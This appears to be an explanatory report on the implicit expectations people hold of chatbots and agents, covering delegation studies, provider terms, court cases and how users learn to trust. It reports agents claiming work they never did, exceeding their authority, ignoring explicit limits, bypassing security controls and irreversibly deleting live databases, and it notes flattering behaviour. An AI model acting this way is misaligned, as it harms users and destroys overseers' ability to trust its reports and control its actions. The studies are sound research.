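In 10.3% of all instances, more than half of the misreporting group, the agent reported actions it never took. The 15.7% for misjudged authority includes 1.2% in which the agent asked when it should have gone ahead, so it overstepped in about 14.4%. The most common single type, at 15.4%, is an agent that keeps running without making progress. In another 13.0%, the agent ignored explicit instructions.

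### Why the counts are not failure rates

The 17.3% is a share of complaints, so it can't show how often agents misreport their tasks. Nobody recorded the total number of tasks users had delegated, and Charlotin's database of court decisions also lacks a total.

The number of posts doesn't give the failure rate either. About 2.7% of the posts describe a failure, but the rest don't all describe successful tasks, since people also post news, questions and advertisements. The labelling was also cautious, and missed about a third of the failures that two researchers identified by hand in a sample of 95 posts. People are also more likely to write about something striking, and they can't write about failures they didn't notice.

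A follow-up study with 73 experienced users of agents shows that the failures people complain about can differ greatly from those they experience. Each participant read short scenarios of five failure types and said whether they had experienced them. Across all 23 types, the Reddit ranking had almost no correlation with how many participants had experienced each type (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). For example, 13 of the 16 participants asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but it makes up 1.3% of the Reddit instances, and none of the 73 mentioned it when asked at the start to recall a failure of their own.

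Only 14 to 17 people judged each type, so the shares who had experienced them are rough estimates. This weakens any correlation, but hardly enough to hide a strong one. The Reddit posts are good evidence of which expectations agents break, but not of how often they do so.

Changes over time are difficult to interpret for a similar reason. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of the monthly instances over the 18 months, while the share of problems with time and resources rose. Models may have become better at following instructions, but since the shares must add up to 100%, the first share could also have fallen because people complained more about other problems. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users have started to delegate larger tasks, which give an agent more opportunity to waste time and money.

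### Grave failures that users expect to miss

The participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, from 1 to 5. They generally thought the more serious failures were harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 for seriousness and exposing information 4.14, compared with 1.83 for misstating which tools the agent has. Other failures they judged both serious and hard to notice included taking consequential steps without asking and reporting work that the agent had not done.

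Many of these ratings are for failures the participant had never experienced. Only 5 of 17 participants had seen an agent bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not. Types of failure that few people have experienced could therefore seem both more serious and harder to notice, which may explain part of the correlation.

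Some participants may also have experienced these failures without noticing, and so couldn't have reported them. The study can't show how many had an agent bypass a control without their knowledge. Measuring that would require comparing users' beliefs about what their agents did with a full record of the agents' actions.

A failure that a user rates as minor can still cause extra work. One participant's agent changed more than it should have, so the participant threw away all the changes and redid the work by hand. They rated the failure "slightly serious" and were somewhat likely to delegate again, but they now check the list of changes themselves instead of relying on the agent's summaries.

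### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed twenty computer science students as they each completed five tasks by delegating to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. After each task, they rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales.

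| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected to this in their comments, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret". The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but regrets that it acted without approval.

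The task description told the students to have the email drafted and sent, so the agent had arguably done what they asked. One student acknowledged this but wrote that a "guardrail" should still stop the agent from taking final actions before a person had reviewed them. Under the implicit contract, "send" meant "show me, then send". A human assistant might well have read the instruction that way if the recipient was somebody's professor.

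The evidence for regret is indirect, because none of the rating scales measured it. The researchers inferred it from the students' comments and their wish for approval. They had asked the students what was most confusing or risky about each task, which invites people to name a risk. The email task also had the lowest success rating of the five, so doubts about the email's quality may explain some of the lower trust. But those doubts are less likely to explain why the wish for approval was so much higher than for any other task.

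High stakes don't explain the wish for approval either. The researchers considered the assignment check the most consequential task, since a student could hand in the wrong file, but it produced the weakest wish for approval. In that task, the agent only named a file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. An email, by contrast, can't be unsent, and somebody else reads it. The study can't separate the effects of these two properties because the email had both.

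Some students also objected to smaller steps. While planning the schedule, the agent saved a file nobody had asked for, and 8 of the 20 students were surprised to find it. One complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file. The schedule was useful and the file harmless, so the objection was to not being told. Each student brought several contracts to one agent in a single 45-minute session.

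### Models ask less when they act

The students wanted the agent to recognise when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short invented scenarios to test whether models can do this. Each contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. In one, a user says "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder", and the proposed action is to move a picture to the trash. In a matching scenario, the action is to delete the picture permanently. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse.

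Ten models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, judged these scenarios. Pochampally then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments, but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

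When judging, Flash-Lite agreed with the human annotators more often than any other model did. A company that chose a model by that score would have picked one that almost never asked when it did the work itself.

Pochampally did not identify the cause of the drop. In the judging test, the model saw a specific action and a list of options that included asking for permission. When acting, it had to come up with the action itself, and nothing mentioned permission. The list may have made the model more cautious. A model that asks less also isn't necessarily overstepping, because it can choose a milder action than the one in the scenario, one that doesn't require permission.

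AuthorizationBench, which Pochampally summarises, measured how often agents exceed their authority. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases in which agents did so. Agents based on four models acted without authorization in 10.5–26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first. Because the tasks come from known failures, these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

In DelegationBench's matched scenarios, making an action irreversible reduced how often models chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made little difference, though the students may have been bothered by the email partly because a professor would see it. Each comparison used only three families of scenarios, so the pattern may not hold in other situations.

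### When the user did state the limit

Pochampally gave three of the models written rules about when to ask, and they followed the rules almost perfectly. Yet ignored instructions are among the most common complaints on Reddit, and some of the best-known deletions happened after the user had set a limit. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent, and it disclosed the unauthorized commands when questioned.

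An agent can also have the right rule but be wrong about what it applies to. Cross describes a developer's account from September 2026, which has not been independently verified. The developer told Claude Code to change only a copy of a project and not to touch the original, but the agent deleted about 48,000 of the original files in 103 seconds. The apparent cause was a Windows directory junction, which makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so the original files looked like part of the copy. Pochampally's tests of written rules would not reveal this kind of error, because each decision in them followed directly from the policy and the facts given.

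An agent's speed also matters. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with a single command to its cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by PocketOS founder Jer Crane. Someone watching the screen could hardly have stepped in, so a question from the agent would have been useful only before it ran the command.

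The "confession" was the agent's reply when Crane asked it to explain itself. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the reply described skipped checks and a wrong assumption about which systems the command would affect. This explanation may be correct, and it would also fit Grigorev's case, but the model generated it after the event, as with the apology to Baude.

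### No single contract to meet

Even a perfectly obedient agent would have to know what its user wants, and people want different things. Three computer science students independently labelled the 156 DelegationBench scenarios. All three chose the same response in 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed in 70, and each chose a different response in seven. Their agreement across the four responses was 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

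Some of this disagreement could come from the labels, since asking for permission and asking for information can look alike. But agreement reached only 0.54 when the choice was just between acting and not acting. The students also judged invented situations in which they had nothing to lose, and their agreement might have been higher or lower if the files had been their own.

Suppose an agent always gave the majority response in the 149 scenarios that had one. In 70 of them, one of the three annotators would have wanted a different response. On average, an annotator would disagree with the agent about 16% of the time (70 of 447 labels), even though no fixed policy could do better.

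The annotators disagreed about whether an agent should stay within the task, and the models were stricter about this than the annotators were. In one pair of scenarios, the user either asks the agent to move a meeting or only asks it to review the calendar and report any conflicts. The proposed action is the same calendar change in both. Across 12 such pairs, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. The share of annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in eight of the 12 cases most annotators still wanted the agent to go ahead.

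This doesn't necessarily conflict with the complaints on Reddit or the students' reaction to the email. People may welcome initiative when a step is small and easily reversed, and resent it otherwise. But two users can give the same instruction and disagree about which steps those are, and the agent receives only the instruction.

Ratings collected by Mittal and colleagues suggest that if an agent has to err, it should err toward asking permission. Participants rated unnecessary requests for permission 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness, among the lowest of all 23 types of error. They were rating a single scenario, though, and someone whose agent interrupts her forty times a day might consider the requests more serious.

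## What have providers promised, and do disclaimers settle it?

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer or an agent deletes the wrong files, the user may ask what the provider promised. Most expectations people bring to AI systems are implicit contracts, but providers also make many statements in their terms of use, privacy policies, help pages, advertising and on-screen warnings. These statements make up the stated contract, and some suggest far more caution than others.

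### What OpenAI tells ChatGPT's users

OpenAI is most cautious in its legal terms. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. These users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice, and to check the output for accuracy before using or sharing it.

OpenAI's publicity makes ChatGPT sound more dependable. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes that publicity at length. The table sets some of those quotations beside the terms and a passage from OpenAI's privacy policy, which ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer* reproduces.

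| Where | What OpenAI told people |
|---|---|
| Launch of GPT-5, August 2025 | It is like having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" |
| Announcement of ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Users can "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries" |
| Help page, on deep research | ChatGPT "reads and synthesizes content across multiple online sources" and cites them |
| Privacy policy, March 2026 | The likeliest next words "may not be the most factually accurate" |
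| Terms of use, January 2026 | Any use of the output is "at your sole risk" |

These statements give conflicting impressions of how much work is left for the user, though none strictly contradicts another, since experts make mistakes too. Booking a trip is not effortless if the user has to check every flight and hotel, as the terms require.

ChatGPT's privacy policy contains the clearest explanation of why it can be wrong, but few people who doubt an answer would think to look there. When a survey asked how AI systems work, most Americans did not pick this explanation.

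The terms also forbid using output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including employment and medical decisions. Yet according to Florida, one OpenAI advertising campaign showed ChatGPT handling human resources issues for a family tamale business. Someone who had seen only the advertisement would not know that the owner of such a business could stay within the terms by having ChatGPT draft a holiday policy but could break them by having it choose whom to lay off.

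Providers also make statements that fall between the advertising and the terms, in product warnings and in documents on how their models should behave. ChatGPT's chat page has long carried a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Most users probably see no other warning. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, including being honest and expressing uncertainty. Anthropic has published a similar document for Claude. These documents describe what the companies are trying to train their models to do, but a user could easily mistake those goals for promises.

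### What the terms take away

OpenAI provides ChatGPT "as is" and disclaims implied warranties, which are promises the law adds to a sale unless the seller excludes them. One such promise is that a product is fit for a particular purpose. Another can arise from a "course of dealing", the way two parties have behaved towards each other in the past. Someone who has checked fifty of ChatGPT's unit conversions and found them all correct may have good reason to trust the next one, but under these terms that record gives her no legal claim if it is wrong.

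The terms limit OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limit would be $240, a small part of the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. OpenAI adds that some states and countries do not allow such limits. Users also agree to take most disputes to private arbitration, though they can opt out within 30 days of opening an account and can still use small claims courts. OpenAI calls the terms the "entire agreement" between it and the user, so it could argue that nothing in its advertising is part of the deal.

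Other companies have used similar language. TechDaily's *AI Companies Warn Users Not to Rely on AI Outputs* quotes October 2025 terms for Microsoft's Copilot that describe the product as "for entertainment purposes only" and warn against relying on it for important advice. This disclaimer conflicts with the product's name, which ordinarily means someone a pilot relies on.

### An airline's chatbot

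The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement concerns Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

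The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to a page that gave the correct policy, so part of the dispute was whether Moffatt should have checked the answer against that page. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation (Rivers, 2024). To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care, that it had carelessly given inaccurate information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

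Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers saw the chatbot as just part of the airline's website, and the airline as responsible for everything on the site.

The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was on the other page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada's last defence was that its tariff, the conditions on which it carries passengers, ruled out the claim. Rivers rejected this because the airline never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88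 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

The case has limited legal reach, though people often cite it as if it had settled that companies are liable for what their chatbots say. Lerners' *It was my chatbot, not me* explains that the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision. Barry Sookman, in the blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), regards the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed automated tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

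The ruling also leaves the effect of disclaimers open. Rivers did not mention any warning that the chatbot could be wrong, and a company that submitted its terms as evidence might do better than Air Canada did. The chatbot was also describing the airline's own policy, which the airline was well placed to get right. If the man who found his pharmacy closed had asked a chatbot on the pharmacy's website, his case would have been close to Moffatt's. He would have a harder case against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, which does not run the pharmacy and told him in its terms to check the chatbot's answers.

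### Who can read a conversation?

Confidentiality is another implicit contract. People type to a chatbot alone, and some think of it as a friend or use it for emotional support, so they might naturally assume that nobody else will read what they write. It is unclear how many do.

OpenAI's terms allow the company to use conversations to provide and improve its services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and keep the services safe. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but OpenAI can still use them for the other purposes. A user who opts out might wrongly conclude that the company can no longer read her chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent and that OpenAI misled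 users about this. No court has ruled on their claims.

A criminal case has tested the assumption more directly. In 2025, Bradley Heppner, an executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, entering some information from his lawyers, and later shared the contents with them. A grand jury charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed that attorney-client privilege barred prosecutors from reading them.

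In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege. This privilege protects a communication if it is between a client and a lawyer, is meant to be and is kept confidential, and is made to obtain or give legal advice. The judge found the documents did not meet at least two of these conditions, and possibly all three.

- Claude is not a lawyer, which in his view was enough to defeat the claim.
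- The exchanges were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected what users typed and what Claude replied, used it for training, and could disclose it to third parties, including government regulators.
- Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice from his lawyers, because they had not told him to use it. Rakoff thought this condition "perhaps" a closer call. He added that Claude disclaims giving legal advice, since it had told the prosecutors who asked that it was not a lawyer.

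The judge also refused to protect the documents under the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared by or for a lawyer in anticipation of a case. Heppner had written them on his own initiative, and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

Rakoff based much of his confidentiality finding on the privacy policy. He wrote that users of Claude consent to the policy and that it puts them on notice, but he made no finding that Heppner had read it. The finding depended on what a person could reasonably expect given the policy, regardless of what Heppner believed. The disclaimer about legal advice is odder evidence. Claude gave it when prosecutors asked whether it could give legal advice, yet Heppner had used the same product to produce reports on his legal defence.

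The ruling is narrower than some commentary has suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the idea that using AI in a legal matter automatically gives up privilege. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says the decision also leaves open whether the result would change with a non-public AI tool or a provider with a different privacy policy. The foundation contrasts the decision with a Michigan federal court's ruling about a person who had used ChatGPT. Unlike Heppner, that person had no lawyer to direct the work.

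Lawyers disagree about whether Rakoff was right. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends his view of privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege too. This is a good question because she would also be giving a confidential message to an AI company, but only to communicate with her lawyer. Rakoff had considered a similar comparison to online word processors and answered that using them does not in itself make anything privileged.

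The courts in *Moffatt* and *Heppner* were answering different questions, which explains why Moffatt did not have to check a linked page while Heppner was bound by a policy he may never have opened. Air Canada wanted to escape the consequences of its own false statement. In Heppner's case, the government only wanted to read documents it had already seized. Anthropic was not a party, and nobody alleged that it had told Heppner his chats were private. So a user can be entitled to compensation when a company misinforms her and still have no protection for an assumption the company never encouraged.

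### The state lawsuits and the federal inquiry

In 2026, several US states argued in court that OpenAI had encouraged users' false expectations. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a state law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. A state is not a party to ChatGPT's terms of use, so their arbitration clause and limit on damages should not bind it.

In part of its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and manage people's health without disclosing that it can be wrong. Florida concludes that ChatGPT cannot perform as the advertising leads consumers to expect. Among other things, the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

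These are allegations, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Florida argues that ChatGPT is unreliable by citing European broadcasters' finding that about 45% of AI answers about the news had significant problems. But Gemini raised that average considerably, and ChatGPT did better. ChatGPT's rate was still high enough to support an argument that people should check its answers about the news before relying on them. The Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

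On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits against OpenAI. The states coordinated the suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the allegations concern serious harm, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The states also argue, according to the summary in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026), that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused that trust. They also accuse the company of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

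OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. New York and California are leading a separate investigation, and New York's subpoena covers OpenAI's advertising practices. OpenAI says it is cooperating, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*.

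The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is at an earlier stage. It has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic to gather information about possible consumer protection violations, but has not accused either company of breaking the law. A spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers marketing materials and privacy policies as well as safety incidents. Axios reported later in October that Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

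### Can a warning move the responsibility to the user?

One can reasonably argue that disclaimers do settle it. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot can't foresee what hundreds of millions of people will do with its answers, but a user knows whether she is settling a bet or choosing a medicine. She can often check an important answer, and courts already expect lawyers to do so. If providers had to pay for every error that someone relied on, they might withdraw free services or make their chatbots refuse many useful requests. On this view, a company that plainly tells people its product makes mistakes has been honest with them, and adults can decide for themselves how much risk to take.

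The opposing argument is that a warning cannot undo an impression that the provider creates everywhere else. Advertisements show the product handling serious work, and the product itself answers confidently and attaches citations that people take as evidence that its answers were checked. The provider also knows much more than the user about how often its system fails and on which tasks. If the provider expects most people to ignore the warning, and designs and sells the product accordingly, the warning protects the provider more than the user.

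Much therefore depends on whether people read warnings and act on them, and they hardly ever read full terms. In a 2014 study, the legal scholar Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and two colleagues tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. The study predates these chatbots, but there is little reason to think people have become more likely to read legal terms since.

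A short warning on the screen is much easier to read, but people who have read it may still do nothing. The Washington lawyer admitted ignoring a warning to check his citations, so he must have known it was there. Some researchers have published papers that still contained a chatbot's statement about its knowledge cutoff. These people were caught, so their cases can't show how often warnings fail. Only a minority of ChatGPT users say they click links, which suggests that few follow the advice to check. But people may check in other ways, or only when an answer matters.

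Ignoring a general warning can also be sensible. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time, and checking an answer takes three minutes (these figures are invented). Checking would save her half a minute per answer on average, so it isn't worth her time. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, checking would save 30 minutes on average and would be worthwhile. The warning under the text box doesn't include an error rate, so she can't make this calculation. It also appears under every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help her tell which ones to doubt, though it can make her more doubtful overall.

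A warning is therefore better at settling who is liable than at preventing the mistake. It carries the most weight when the user has a duty to check and the means to do so, as a lawyer does. It carries much less when the user asked the chatbot because she had no other way to find out, or reasonably believed that the system had already checked. A fair warning would have to correct that belief, and "can make mistakes" does not, because it is also true of databases and search engines.

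US consumer law leaves room for both arguments. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, the test is whether a statement or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and accurate fine print does not necessarily cure a misleading headline. None of the 2026 state suits seems to have produced a ruling on this point yet. A court that applied a similar test to the tamale advertisement would have to consider what a reasonable small-business owner would conclude from it, and whether one line under a text box would change that conclusion.

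## Do expectations correct themselves with use?

Even if few people act on warnings, users might learn from experience what an AI system can do. To do so, they have to notice that the system failed, trace the failure to the right cause, and apply the lesson to a system that still behaves the same way. Even attentive people often fail to learn from experience. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, yet the developers believed afterwards that they had saved time. Those tools are long out of date, but the developers had misjudged their own working time, which they were well placed to observe.

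### Noticing the failure

For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the 2023–2024 collection described earlier. The model classified 63% of them as containing a failure. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

The 79% figure may overstate how many failures went unnoticed, because most of the conversations had only one user message, and someone who spotted the mistake and left would look the same as someone who believed the answer. In longer conversations the share fell to 50%. Still, people who believe an invented answer learn nothing from it, which may be why some WildChat users kept making the same mistaken request.

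Experiments with planted errors give a better idea of what people miss. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In the other two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

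Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. When they missed it, they usually still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Better Python programmers caught more defects, but people with more experience with AI agents did not.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had actually performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can learn to check better when someone shows them what they missed. Users of real agents rarely get such feedback, and the most serious failures may be among the hardest to notice.

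A gradual decline is also easy to miss. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings with an AI system's help. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it worse in stages. It correctly classified 90% of the first ten recordings and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly.

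### Finding the right cause

Some of the physicians seem to have blamed themselves. Half of the physicians recorded their own judgement before seeing the system's. These first judgements stayed about as accurate throughout, but the physicians' confidence in them fell before their trust in the AI did. A disagreement between a physician and an AI shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

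People who blame the chatbot can still explain its behaviour in very different ways. For *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) interviewed 20 people after they had used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and received nonsensical replies. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models interpreted a strange reply as an error, while novices thought the system was acting on its own. ChatGPT had seemed polite and soothing, but after such replies it seemed like an alien or like a possibly hostile humanlike being.

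A user who recognises an error can rephrase the question or check the next answer, while one who suspects hostility may become wary of the chatbot without learning which questions it handles badly. But even an experienced user who recognises an error may not know whether it came from the model, the search tool or the prompt. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, about 12% of responses to a factual error attributed the error to the user's input and 11% to missing or outdated knowledge.

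Users may also apply what they learn from one task to another where it doesn't hold. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people decide whether to accept a simulated AI's work on grammar, travel plans and questions about pictures. The researchers set the AI's accuracy separately for each kind of task. Yet for every extra ten points participants gave the AI at the end of one task, they gave it three or four extra points at the start of the next. Success at grammar was no evidence of success at travel planning in this study, though some carry-over is sensible when the same system does both tasks.

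### How much a bad experience changes

Within each kind of task, participants in that experiment changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and holds that belief as strongly as if she had already seen it get nine out of ten answers right. She then checks ten more answers and finds that five are right. By Bayes' rule, she should count 14 right answers out of 20 and expect 70% accuracy. If she moves only half as far, she will expect 80%.

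The bids that Anthis and colleagues collected also changed little with the number of errors. Participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid to use it on new ones, with 50 cents to earn from each success. If the tool did as well on the new diagrams, it was worth up to 45 cents per attempt after one error and 25 cents after five. Average bids fell by only 6 cents across that 20-cent drop, from 27 to 21. The average bid after one error was also well below 45 cents, perhaps because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

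A run of confident errors can have a lasting effect. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game in which people saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, along with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite high stated confidence.

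That group then bet less per answer than a group that saw no such run (about 5 cents compared with 7) and won less money. The AI had returned to its earlier reliability, but participants had no way of knowing this. Three confident errors had a statistically significant effect on later bets, but a single one did not.

Outside the laboratory, errors do not always drive people away. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, while frustration and repeated rewording predicted giving up. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when a failed exchange is put right. The apologies may also just indicate which students were engaged enough to point out mistakes. If apologies do bring students back, some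 of their trust is unwarranted, because an apology doesn't make the next answer more accurate.

### When an update breaks a good expectation

Even if a user learns exactly when to trust a system, an update may make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may act on bad advice in the cases she has stopped checking.

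Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The game used in the experiment shows why the score matters. Players decided whether objects were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct verdict from the AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer without the AI.

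In an invented example, the old AI judges 100 objects and is wrong only about the 20 blue squares. A player who has learned this accepts its verdicts on the other 80. The table shows what happens if she keeps doing so after the AI is updated.

| Version | Accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, wrong about 20 blue squares | 80% | – | 80 × 4 = 320 cents |
| Update that is wrong about only 15 of the blue squares | 85% | 80 ÷ 80 = 1 | 80 × 4 = 320 cents |
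| Update that is wrong about 15 red circles instead | 85% | 65 ÷ 80 = 0.81 | 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents |

Both updates are equally accurate, but the second costs her nearly all her earnings. Once she learns the new pattern, she can earn 340 cents with either update, so the loss is temporary unless another update changes the pattern.

The experiment had 150 rounds, and an update halfway through raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players whose update introduced new errors did worse than players would have done with the old AI. Compatible updates improved results.

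Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary retraining often produces incompatible updates. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions performed better overall, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Many real updates involve a smaller increase in training data, so their scores may be higher. Penalising new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

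People may count on a chatbot for much more than correct answers. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and other older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users objected, often because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. The company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. These users had an implicit contract about how the chatbot would talk to them, which an accuracy test would not have measured. Unlike the doctor in the example, they could see that something had changed.

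### When a false expectation comes true

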